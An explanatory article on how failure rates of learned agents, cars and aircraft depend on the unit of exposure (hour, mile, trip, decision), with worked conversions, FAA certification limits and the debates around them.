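# Failure rates of learned agents per hour, per mile, per episode and per decision

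## What a failure rate is divided by, and how one unit is converted into another

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of exposure, meaning the time, distance or activity during which a failure could have happened. Engineers use different units of exposure for different machines, and *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives two examples. The software-based protection system of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, was required to have a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand, where a demand is an event that requires a safety function to act. For aircraft flight control, which works continuously, the requirement might be 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Which requirement is stricter depends on how often demands occur at the reactor. If one occurred every million hours, or 114 years, both requirements would allow the same rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

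Failure rates for agents trained by machine learning can be given in several units. A company can count the failures of a self-driving car by the hour, mile, trip or steering command, and those of a software assistant by the conversation, task or action. Comparing two rates in different units requires converting one of them first. The conversion is mostly multiplication, but the assumptions behind it take more care.

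### Agents, decisions and episodes

An agent is a system that interacts with its environment through a sequence of actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop in which a rule called the policy determines an action from the agent's internal state, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its state before acting again. A learned agent gets its policy, often a neural network, from training, while older control systems followed rules written by a programmer. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a policy to maximize the total reward over a sequence of actions.

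A decision, or step, is one choice of action. The designer decides how much a step includes. For a self-driving car, a step may be one steering and braking command, issued every tenth of a second, or the choice of a route. For an agent built on a language model, it may be one tool call, such as a web search.

An episode is a run from a start state to an end or a reset, such as a game, a trip or a conversation. Its length is generally random. In Murphy's example of a chatbot, the number of exchanges depends on what the chatbot does and how the user responds. The horizon is the number of steps over which someone counts the agent's failures, and in a finite-horizon problem that number is fixed and known beforehand. Some agents could interact forever, and these have no episodes unless someone imposes them.

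Most of what follows applies to failures of any kind. Safety work focuses on catastrophes, which are failures so severe that a single one is unacceptable. Whoever sets the target decides which failures are that severe.

### Rates, probabilities and hazards

A rate has a unit and no upper limit. A machine can fail twice an hour, which is the same as 48 times a day. A probability lies between 0 and 1 and applies to a stated exposure, such as the next hour. If this machine's failures arrive at random, the chance that it fails at least once in that hour is about 86%.

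People often confuse a failure rate with a probability of failure, sometimes deliberately. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explicitly uses "failure rate" for both a true rate and a probability of failure per mile. IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, still uses the abbreviation PFH, which originally stood for "probability of failure per hour", although its definitions, as quoted in the chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, now describe PFH as an average frequency. The difference is negligible at the values these engineers work with. A rate of 10⁻⁸ per mile gives a probability of failure over one mile that differs from 10⁻⁸ by too little to measure.

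A failure probability is ambiguous unless the exposure is stated. A limit of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission is ten times as strict as 10⁻⁹ for one hour. Even "per year" can mislead, because it doesn't specify which hours of the year count. Idaho National Laboratory's *Glossary* for reactor safety data analysis defines exposure time as the time during which the events of interest can occur, and requires units as specific as "reactor-critical-years" or "site-calendar-hours". A car driven for one hour a day accumulates 365 driving hours in a year of 8,760 calendar hours, so its crash rate is 24 times higher per driving hour than per calendar hour.

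The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next small unit of exposure, given no failure so far. In the notation that Idaho National Laboratory uses, with T for the time of failure and Δt for a short interval,

h(t)Δt ≈ Pr(t < T ≤ t + Δt | T > t).

The condition after the bar matters for systems that can fail only once. If 1,000 identical machines start running and a tenth of the survivors break down for good each month, the hazard stays at 10% a month. The monthly count of failures falls from 100 to 90 to 81 only because fewer machines are left to fail. For a system that is repaired after each failure, "failure rate" in the laboratory's glossary means a frequency, the expected number of failures per unit of time. This frequency applies to a car that keeps braking too late, while the hazard applies to an accident that destroys the car.

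### Two models and a bound

Suppose each decision fails with the same probability p, whatever happened at the decisions before it. Statisticians call this a Bernoulli process. One decision goes well with probability 1 − p, n decisions in a row go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one failure in n decisions is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, apply this model to programs that run repeatedly on fresh inputs, often 10 to 100 times a second. They treat failures as random because the program's surroundings feed it an unpredictable sequence of inputs, a few of which trigger a fault. The program itself does not wear out, and it either contains the fault or does not. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* makes the same argument in response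 to engineers who hold that statistics has no place in software because software failures are systematic. The argument also applies to a trained policy whose parameters no longer change. Some policies also choose their actions partly at random, which adds a second source of chance but does not change the formula.

To bring in time, let the agent make K decisions per unit of time, so that n = Kt. When p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p, and (1 − p)^(Kt) is very nearly exp(−Kpt). Writing λ for Kp, the chance of at least one failure by time t becomes

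1 − exp(−λt).

This is the formula for a Poisson process, in which failures arrive at a constant rate λ and the number in one stretch of time doesn't affect the number in the next. It suits exposure that isn't naturally divided into separate units, and the exposure can be measured in something other than time. Zhao and colleagues model crashes and deaths as a Bernoulli process in which each driven mile is a trial, and use Poisson-type processes for disengagements, when control passes from the automated system to the human driver.

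For small exposures, the two formulas are approximately np and λt. The series for 1 − exp(−λt) is λt − (λt)²/2 plus further terms that shrink quickly, so λt overstates the chance of failure by a fraction of about λt/2. That is about 0.5% at λt = 0.01 and 5% at λt = 0.1, which is still small compared with the uncertainty in most failure data. At larger values the approximation becomes poor. A language-model agent that ruins its task at 1% of tool calls has a 63% chance of ruining a task of 100 calls, but np gives 100%. For 200 calls the true chance is 87%, but np gives 2, which can't be a probability. It is the expected number of failures if the agent could carry on after each one.

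A system that fails once in N hours on average has a 37% chance of running for N hours without failing. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) prove a rougher version of this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. They show that if each independent sample has probability p of an accident, the chance of seeing no accidents in 1/p samples is at least e⁻², about 14%. They conclude that a test of that length cannot reliably distinguish a car with accident probability p from one that never has accidents.

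Both models assume that an agent's decisions are independent, but they are not. A car that misreads a wet road at one moment will probably misread it a tenth of a second later. The union bound, which does not require independence, is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. It holds because the expected number of failures per run equals the sum of the separate failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. Each run with a failure adds at least one to the total, so the share of runs with a failure cannot exceed the average number of failures per run.

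Safety engineers rely on the bound because the exact calculation becomes too long. *Probability for Regulatory Requirements*, a MathPages article on aircraft certification rules, notes that the exact formula for 30 overlapping combinations of component failures has more than a billion terms. The simple sum has 30 terms and is safe to use because it overestimates the probability of failure.

Multiplying the failure probability per decision, p, by the number of decisions in a run, n, gives an upper limit on the chance that the run contains a failure. How far np overestimates that chance depends on how failures cluster. Suppose a run has 12,000 decisions, each with failure probability 10⁻⁹. If no two failures ever fall in the same run, the chance of a run with a failure is exactly np, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. If failures are independent, it is slightly less. If they always come together, so that a run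 fails at every decision or at none, it is only 10⁻⁹. When the dependence is unknown, the chance could be anywhere between 10⁻⁹ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, a range of about four orders of magnitude.

The hazard at each step is the probability of failure given that nothing has failed so far, so the product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)… gives the exact probability of a run without failure, without assuming independence. The simple formula then requires every h to equal the same number p.

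### One agent in four units

If a driving agent makes ten decisions a second, averages 30 miles per hour and takes 20-minute trips, it makes 36,000 decisions per hour. It drives a mile in two minutes, making 1,200 decisions. Each trip covers ten miles and involves 12,000 decisions.

A hazard of 10⁻⁹ per decision, multiplied by the number of decisions in each unit, is 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per mile and 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per trip. Multiplication works here because the largest of these numbers is far below 0.01, so rates and probabilities agree to four digits or more. Conversely, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, divided by 36,000 decisions per hour, is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per decision.

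| Exposure unit | Decisions in one unit | Starting from 10⁻⁹ per decision | Starting from 10⁻⁹ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Mile | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Trip (20 minutes) | 12,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Hour | 36,000 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |

At ten decisions a second and an average speed of 30 mph, one failure in a billion decisions is one failure in about 28,000 hours or 830,000 miles. A single car driven for an hour a day would take 76 years to accumulate that many hours, but a fleet would fail more often in proportion to its number of cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the probability of a fatal accident for a human driver at 10⁻⁶ per hour. If every failure of the agent were fatal, it would be 36 times as dangerous as the human driver.

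"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes 10⁻⁹ fatalities per hour of driving as the rate that society would accept from a machine. It estimates that supporting such a claim would take a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour.

Butler and Finelli did the backward calculation for flight software. They rearranged the exponential formula into p = −ln(1 − P)/(Kt), where p is the permitted probability of failure per input, P is the permitted probability of failure over the mission, K is the input rate and t is the mission length. With P = 10⁻⁹, a ten-hour mission and ten inputs a second, p is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. This is a tenth of the figure for the driving agent, entirely because the same 10⁻⁹ applies to ten hours instead of one.

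Dividing an hourly target by the number of decisions per hour gives a per-decision limit that is sufficient for meeting the target, but stricter than necessary for an agent whose failures are heavily clustered. By the union bound, an agent whose failure probability is at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ at every decision has at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing within an hour. An agent whose failures come in bursts can have a higher average failure probability per decision and still meet the hourly target, because a burst of fifty bad decisions in one skid counts as only one failed hour.

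### What a conversion takes for granted

Converting one unit into another requires a speed, a decision frequency or an episode length. Some of these are easy to find. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) estimates from a survey that drivers in the United States made 232 billion trips in 2024, spent 96 billion hours on them and covered 2.95 trillion miles. Dividing these totals gives an average speed of 30.7 miles per hour and an average trip of 24.8 minutes and 12.7 miles. The example's assumed speed of 30 miles per hour is close to the survey average, but its assumed trip of 20 minutes is too short. With the survey's trip length, the example's rate per trip rises from 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

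Converting published figures to the same unit can also reveal a disagreement between them. Zhao and colleagues use United States government data for 2013 to put the human driver's probability of a fatality event at 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. At 30.7 miles per hour, that is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a third of the 10⁻⁶ that the Mobileye paper gives. The Mobileye figure is evidently a round number, but the difference is large enough that a car could be twice as dangerous as Zhao's benchmark driver and still safer than Mobileye's.

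Decision frequency is a less reliable conversion factor than speed because designers choose it. To meet a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a controller that runs ten times a second may fail on at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its decisions, and one that runs a hundred times a second on at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Butler and Finelli also consider a slow system that takes one input a minute, for which the limit is 1.67 × 10⁻¹¹. Readers therefore can't judge safety from a failure rate per decision unless they also know the decision frequency. Engineers also can't assume that the rate per decision stays the same when the frequency changes, because two commands issued a hundredth of a second apart respond to almost the same scene and will mostly be right or wrong together.

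*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) converts a human fatal-accident probability of at most about one in 250 million kilometres into a rate per camera frame. The conversion depends on how far the car travels per frame, which the paper assumes is between 1 and 10 metres. The paper also varies the distance per fatal accident from 250 million to 2.5 billion kilometres. The resulting rate ranges from one fatal accident per 25 billion frames to one per 2.5 trillion. This hundredfold range combines a tenfold uncertainty in the distance per frame with a tenfold uncertainty in the distance per accident.

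*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that no parameter of a Bernoulli process involves time, so for a safety function that acts on demand, the probability of failure per demand does not by itself determine an hourly failure rate. The conversion also requires a model of how demands arrive, which is a separate random process. If the probability of failure is 10⁻³ per demand, the rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour with one demand a year and 10⁻³ per hour with one demand an hour.

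When episodes vary in length and failures are rare, a conversion needs only the mean length, because the expected number of failures per episode is p times the mean number of steps. When failures are common, using the mean length overestimates the share of episodes with a failure. Suppose that a chatbot makes a serious error in 1% of its replies, and that half of its conversations run to 10 replies and half to 190. The mean is 100 replies, and the Bernoulli formula with n = 100 predicts an error in 63% of conversations. The true share is 47%, because many of the errors fall in long conversations that already contain one, and each conversation is counted only once.

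A conversion also assumes that the hazard is constant throughout the exposure. If all of the driving agent's risk came from parking, at 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per trip, the rate measured over 20-minute trips would be 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That rate would hold for other 20-minute trips, but for hour-long trips it would predict 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per trip, three times the true rate, because a longer trip still ends in only one parking manoeuvre.

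Aviation has the same problem with take-off and landing. MathPages shows that the exponential formula is still exact for a whole flight if λ is the mean rate over that flight, however unevenly the risk is spread. That mean does not apply to part of a flight, or to a flight that divides its time differently between climb, cruise and landing. Butler and Finelli note that if p changed over the mission, testers would have to estimate it separately at every point of interest, which would take even more testing than if p were constant.

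A hazard that is constant in one unit will usually vary in another. Suppose a driving agent has a hazard of 60 failures per million hours on every kind of road. That is 4 failures per million miles in a city at 15 miles per hour, but 1 per million miles on a highway at 60 miles per hour. Both rates can be constant only if speed is fixed, which is nearly true of large airliners but far from true of cars. According to MathPages, the typical cruising speed of large airliners is roughly 500 miles per hour for all models, so their fatalities per passenger mile are nearly proportional to catastrophic failures per flight hour.

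The usage mix in testing therefore has to match the customer's. If testers drive half of their miles in the city and half on the highway, they will measure 2.5 failures per million miles. A customer who drives 90% of their miles in the city will experience 3.7 with the same car and software. The mismatch can be much worse when the test miles are easy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a developer could accumulate miles on empty roads, where nothing challenges the car's driving policy, so they regard a generic count of miles driven as insufficient assurance. No conversion factor can correct for this, because the count omits the failures that crowded roads would have provoked.

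### Averages of ratios and ratios of totals

There are two ways to average a failure rate over trips or flights of unequal length, and they can give very different results. One is to calculate the rate for each flight and take the mean. The other is to divide the total failures by the total hours.

Suppose an aircraft makes two flights, one of one hour and one of ten hours, and each has a 2 × 10⁻⁹ probability of catastrophe because nearly all the danger is in takeoff and landing. The rate is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for the short flight and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for the long one. The mean of these rates is 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, which exceeds a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Dividing the sum of the probabilities by the total hours instead gives 4 × 10⁻⁹ / 11, or about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is well within the limit.

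According to MathPages, certification rules define the "average probability per flight hour" as the mean probability of failure per flight divided by the mean flight length. The number of flights cancels, so this equals the sum of the per-flight probabilities divided by the total flight hours.

Dividing a failure rate per hour by average speed gives the rate per mile, provided the average is total distance divided by total time. A car that drives ten miles in the city at 15 miles per hour and ten miles on the highway at 60 takes 40 minutes for the first part and 10 for the second. It covers 20 miles in 50 minutes, so its average speed is 24 miles per hour, not the 37.5 given by the mean of the two speeds. If the agent driving it fails 60 times per million hours, dividing by 24 gives the correct rate of 2.5 failures per million miles. Dividing by 37.5 gives 1.6, which understates the rate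 by about a third.

The mean of ratios gives the hourly rate to expect on a flight picked at random, with short flights counting as much as long ones. It cannot predict how many failures there will be. Multiplying the ratio of totals by the 11 hours flown gives the 4 × 10⁻⁹ catastrophes expected on the two flights together, while multiplying the mean of ratios by the same 11 hours gives three times as many.

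## The case for counting by the hour

Counting failures by the hour suits machines that work continuously, such as an aircraft's flight controls, a ventilator, or a learned controller that balances a walking robot beside its owner. Any of these can fail and hurt someone whenever it is running, so its running hours measure how long people are exposed to that danger. A reactor's protection system is different because it acts only on demand.

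Air traffic planners also count collisions between cruising aircraft by the hour. According to *Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, the International Civil Aviation Organization's target for such collisions is 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour for each dimension of separation.

Counting by the hour also makes it possible to add up the risks of machines that do different tasks and make different types of decisions, such as a robot arm and a self-driving truck. Suppose a worker spends six hours a day next to an arm that causes 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour, and two hours in a truck that causes 10⁻⁶ per hour. The expected number of serious injuries is 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ a day, and the truck accounts for more than three quarters of it.

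Many physical parts also fail at a fairly steady rate over time. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States, tells manufacturers to use the constant failure rate that a component has after its early defects have shown up and before it wears out. If a part's failures depend on the number of flights instead, the manufacturer should count flights. This argument for hours is weaker for a learned agent because its trained policy, unlike its cameras and motors, does not age.

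### The rule for airliners

The FAA document, Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, describes one acceptable way to comply with a regulation that the agency revised in the same month in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Manufacturers first sort failure conditions (the states in which failures can leave an airplane) into five classes by severity. The more severe the class, the rarer its conditions must be.

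| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Limit per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | Any | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, or distress and possibly injuries among passengers | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
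| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

The limits are approximate. The FAA accepts a calculated value of up to twice the limit for a major condition and three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one, and sometimes more, so a catastrophic condition at 3 × 10⁻⁹ can pass. European guidance, in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, uses the same five classes and limits.

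The FAA describes an extremely improbable condition as one that nobody expects to occur during the entire operating life of all airplanes of a type. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour meets that description only for a fleet of limited size.

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour dates from the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted the combined rate of all catastrophic system failures to stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Checking that total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and limited each to 10⁻⁹ per hour. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would reach 10⁻⁶ per hour, the regulators' estimate for severe accidents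 from all causes.

To satisfy the rule, a manufacturer must meet the number and also ensure that no single failure can lead to a catastrophe. The FAA treats several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The agency applies its numbers only to hazards it calls "statistically controllable". It classifies design mistakes as errors, not failures, and expects manufacturers of complex systems to prevent them through disciplined development and checking.

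If a learned agent steers into a wall while all its hardware is working, its mistake fits the FAA's description of an error better than its description of a failure. Developers of learned agents can therefore take a unit and a target from aviation, but not an accepted method of showing that a trained policy meets the target.

### From a flight to an hour

The limits apply to the "average probability per flight hour". To calculate it, a manufacturer estimates the probability of the failure condition on each flight in the relevant period, takes the mean, and divides it by the estimated length of an average flight.

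MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* explains why the probability per flight is divided by flight length. The original aim was to keep the chance that a given system causes a catastrophe in 10 million flight hours below 1 in 100. If the mean flight lasts T hours, those hours contain 10⁷/T flights. If P is the average probability per flight, the requirement is (10⁷/T) × P < 10⁻², or P/T < 10⁻⁹. Aircraft on one-hour routes make ten times as many flights in those hours as aircraft on ten-hour routes, so the system must be ten times less likely to fail on each flight to meet the same hourly limit.

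The average flight can be a poor basis for estimating risk when the risk rises with flight time. A fluid leak, for example, may be harmless on a flight of average length but critical on a longer one. In such cases the FAA asks for a better model of the flight.

Converting between flights and hours also requires the mean duration of the flights that supplied the data. The FAA publishes a list of probabilities that manufacturers may use without further justification, and it gives figures for some events both per flight and per flight hour. The probability of a lavatory fire is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, which implies flights of about 1.7 hours. The probability of exceeding the maximum operating speed is 2 × 10⁻³ per flight and 3 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, which implies flights of about 6.7 hours. Using the first duration to convert the second probability would produce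 an error of a factor of four.

### Failures that nobody notices

Some failures do no harm when they happen and stay hidden until another part fails. If a backup pump breaks at a rate of λ per hour and mechanics check it every T hours, the chance that it is broken rises from zero just after a check to about λT just before the next. The FAA calls T the exposure time.

If the backup pump fails at a rate of λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and is checked every T = 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed reaches 1 in 1,000 by the end of the interval. If the main pump also fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour, the rate of losing both pumps at that point is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Checking the backup only every 10,000 hours would raise this rate to 10⁻⁸ per hour, even though neither pump has become less reliable.

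The FAA therefore limits λT itself, normally to 1/1,000, for hidden failures that could contribute to a catastrophe. In one of its examples, a catastrophe requires both a hidden failure and a second failure that has a 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ chance of occurring on a 2.5-hour flight. The hidden failure occurs at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and can last 1,000 hours, so its probability reaches 4/1,000. The combined probability is 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. That is within the limit for catastrophes, but the design does not comply because 4/1,000 exceeds the limit on λT. Without this second limit, a design could meet the average limit even if it left aircraft one failure away from catastrophe for long periods.

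Engineers disagree about how an hourly average should treat hidden failures. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, whose author helped update the industry's guide to safety assessment, criticizes the FAA's 2024 formula as an incoherent attempt to count how often a failure arises. It argues that the risk depends on how many flights take place with the failure present.

In the author's example, a hidden failure arises seven times in the life of a fleet. If it lasts ten flights each time, the fleet makes 70 flights on which one more failure would be catastrophic. If mechanics check only every 10,000 flights, the same seven failures lead to 70,000 such flights.

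MathPages' *The Arsenal Companion* counts the flights on which the failure is present. For a single part with a hidden failure and a small failure probability, this averages λT/2 per flight, which the analyst then divides by the mean flight duration. For the backup pump on five-hour flights, this gives 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, a hundred times the rate at which the pump breaks. MathPages is right that the rate of breaking can't measure this risk by itself. The FAA's limit on λT accounts for exposure time, but it covers only hidden failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Many conditions in the "major" class are hidden too, and the averaging formula still matters for those.

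The same arithmetic applies to the safeguards around a learned agent. Suppose a warehouse robot has a program to stop it near people, and that program crashes without warning once in 10,000 hours. If staff test the program once a week, the chance that it is not working reaches 1.7% just before each test. Daily tests would keep that chance below 0.25%.

### Easy hours and the phase exception

An hourly rate counts all hours equally, even though some are far more dangerous. A household robot may be switched on 24 hours a day but handle hot pans for only 15 minutes. If it burns someone once in 10,000 hours of handling them, it burns someone once in 960,000 hours of operation. The hours it spends idle or doing easy work make it look 96 times safer. If its owner switched it off for 12 of those hours each day, its hourly burn rate would double, although nobody would get burned more often.

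Aviation regulators have an answer to this objection for failures that matter only in one phase of flight. In *System Design Analysis* (1982), the FAA told manufacturers to state the risk of a function used only at a specific time, such as takeoff or landing, for that part of the flight instead of for an average hour. Under the current version, in paragraph 7.6.1.4 of the 2024 circular, the manufacturer calculates a probability per flight and converts it to an hourly figure by dividing by one hour, however long the flight lasts.

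A catastrophic failure that can happen only during landing might have a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, on an aircraft whose flights average five hours. Dividing by five hours gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and the design passes. Under the exception, the divisor is one hour, so hours of cruising, when this failure cannot happen, no longer lower the rate. The result is 5 × 10⁻⁹, which exceeds even the usual threefold tolerance, and the design does not pass.

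The one-hour divisor is a convention and doesn't measure how dangerous the landing is. If the landing phase lasts six minutes, the failure rate during that phase is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. In effect, the exception sets a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight for every airliner. This is stricter than averaging over the flight time if the flight lasts more than an hour, but more lenient if it is shorter. On a 30-minute flight, a landing failure with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would average 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, but under the exception it counts as 10⁻⁹.

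MathPages rejects the exception and argues that the FAA has misunderstood why the calculation divides by flight length. In the landing example, 10 million flight hours include two million landings, each with a 5 × 10⁻⁹ chance of catastrophe. The total chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100, the same as for a failure that can happen at any time at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. According to MathPages, the experts who drafted new guidance in 2002 deliberately removed an earlier form of the exception, and the FAA has made American practice conflict with European practice by bringing it back.

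A system that is dangerous only briefly can still fail a limit on its average hourly risk. MathPages describes a system that is dangerous only in the first 30 minutes of a flight, when its hazard is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so its probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁸ per flight. On ten-hour flights, the average is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour and the system just passes. On two-hour flights, the average is 5 × 10⁻⁹ and the system fails, because the aircraft takes off five times as often in the same number of hours. Under the FAA's exception, the risk would count as 10⁻⁸ for either flight length, and the system would fail in both cases.

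MathPages' argument is stronger if the purpose is to limit deaths for a given amount of flying. The exception is more useful for judging the landing system itself, which does not become more reliable when an airline uses it on longer routes. Someone buying a household robot also wants to know how safely it cooks, whatever else it does.

The exception is also narrow, because it covers only failures that are irrelevant outside certain phases. Read literally, it would not apply to a failure with the same risk at landing but a negligible risk during cruise, so the manufacturer could average that failure over five hours and pass. Many learned agents have no comparable phases. An office assistant built on a language model might delete the wrong file at any time, so nobody can identify the dangerous hours in advance.

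Some organizations allow either unit. A United States Air Force (USAF) airworthiness bulletin defines the probability of a mishap as the chance that it occurs in either one flying hour or one sortie (a single flight).

### Which hours to count for a software agent

The meaning of an hour is fairly clear in aviation. The FAA's 1982 circular defined flight time as the time from when an aircraft first moved under its own power for a flight until it came to rest after landing. Nearly all large airliners also cover a similar distance in an hour of flight. Concorde was an exception because it cruised at more than twice the speed of other airliners, so the same number of failures per hour would have meant fewer than half as many per mile.

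Software agents can differ in speed by much more than that, and their hours can be measured in elapsed time, computing time, or the time a person would need for the same work. Suppose an agent does office tasks that would each take a skilled person an hour, and it makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 tasks. Each task takes it six minutes on eight processors, or 0.8 processor-hours. Its developer then makes it ten times faster, so that a task takes 36 seconds, and it still makes the same mistakes.

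| Clock | Hours per task, before and after | Mistakes per 1,000 hours, before | Mistakes per 1,000 hours, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0.1 → 0.01 | 10 | 100 |
| Computing time, if the speed-up comes from ten times as many processors | 0.8 → 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Computing time, if it comes from processors ten times as fast | 0.8 → 0.08 | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| Time a person would need | 1 → 1 | 1 | 1 |

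If an agent starts finishing a batch of 1,000 tasks in 10 hours instead of 100, and the expected number of mistakes per batch stays at one, its expected mistakes per elapsed hour rise tenfold. A regulator who limited mistakes per elapsed hour could ban the fast version and approve the slow one, although both do the same work equally well.

An operator could also meet such a limit by adding pauses. If the fast agent had to wait for a person's approval after each task and completed only one task an hour, its mistakes per 1,000 elapsed hours would fall from 100 to one. The rate would fall this much even if the approvals caught no mistakes.

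Elapsed time is still the right measure for the people who have to deal with the mistakes, because they do not work ten times faster when the agent does. If the agent works without pauses, a supervisor on an eight-hour shift can expect 0.08 serious mistakes from the slow version and 0.8 from the fast one. The daily total also rises tenfold when the owner uses the extra speed to give the agent ten times as much work.

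Computing time is harder to defend as a measure of safety. It shows how much hardware the agent used, but a new chip can do far more work in an hour than an old one. As the table shows, a tenfold speed-up can leave the failure rate per processor-hour unchanged or multiply it by ten, depending on how the developer achieved it.

The time a person would need for the work is the most useful of these measures for comparing an agent with a human worker. If a professional makes one comparable mistake in 2,000 working hours, the agent makes twice as many on the same work at either speed. Measured by elapsed time, the agent would seem 20 times worse than the professional before the speed-up and 200 times worse afterwards.

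Measuring in human-hours, or in human-minutes as some researchers do, requires an estimate of how long people take. If skilled workers need between 30 minutes and two hours for one of these tasks, the agent's rate is between 0.5 and 2 mistakes per 1,000 human-hours. There may be no data for this estimate if no person has ever done the work.

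## The case for counting by the mile or the trip

A vehicle's work is easier to measure than an office assistant's, because its job is to move people or goods over a distance. If a delivery company's vans must cover ten million miles next year, the expected number of crashes is ten times their crash rate per million miles, however fast they drive. Counting idle hours in a depot would lower the crash rate per hour but leave the rate per mile unchanged.

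Miles are also convenient because odometers record them and US government agencies publish yearly totals for human drivers by area and road type. Researchers can divide police-reported crashes by these totals, so the human crash rate per mile has become a common standard for judging whether a self-driving car is acceptable.

Federal rules require companies to report the crashes of automated vehicles but not the miles they drive, and companies do not always publish their mileage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) calculated crash rates for only one operator of driverless cars, the robotaxi company Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the share of crashes that each crash type makes up. This method can show that one type is an unusually large share of a fleet's crashes, but not how often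 the fleet crashes, because the shares would be the same if every type became ten times as common.

Mileage also leaves out the time a car spends stopped, when other drivers can still run into it. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) examined 168 crashes of self-driving cars being tested in California between 2014 and 2019, and in 41% of them the self-driving car had stopped. If two fleets drive the same number of miles, the one that spends more time waiting in traffic is more exposed to these crashes.

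### When the safer agent depends on the unit

Suppose driving agent A has 1.2 crashes per million miles and averages 20 miles per hour, while agent B has 1.0 crashes per million miles and averages 60 miles per hour. A needs 50,000 hours to drive a million miles, and B needs about 16,700.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed (miles per hour) | 20 | 60 |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.2 | 1.0 |
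| Crashes per million hours | 24 | 60 |
| Expected crashes in ten million miles of deliveries | 12 | 10 |
| Expected crashes in 2,000 hours on board | 0.048 | 0.12 |

B is safer per mile and A is safer per hour. The rate per mile matters to the delivery company, which has a fixed amount of work to do and will have fewer crashes if it uses B. The rate per hour matters to an attendant who rides along for 2,000 hours a year, whatever distance the van covers. The attendant is safer with A, because B drives three times as many miles in those hours and its crash rate per mile is only slightly lower.

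The order reverses because B travels three times as fast as A, while A crashes only 1.2 times as often per mile as B. If B averaged less than 24 miles per hour with the same crash rate per mile, it would be safer by both measures.

Which car is safer for a passenger depends on what they do with the time the faster one saves. A passenger with a fixed commute of ten miles is safer with B, but one who responds to a faster car by moving farther from work, and still spends an hour a day on the road, is safer with A.

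The agent that averaged 20 miles per hour probably drove on city streets, and the one that averaged 60 probably drove on highways. They may never have faced the same traffic, so neither ranking shows which agent drives better.

### Adjusting for roads, places and times

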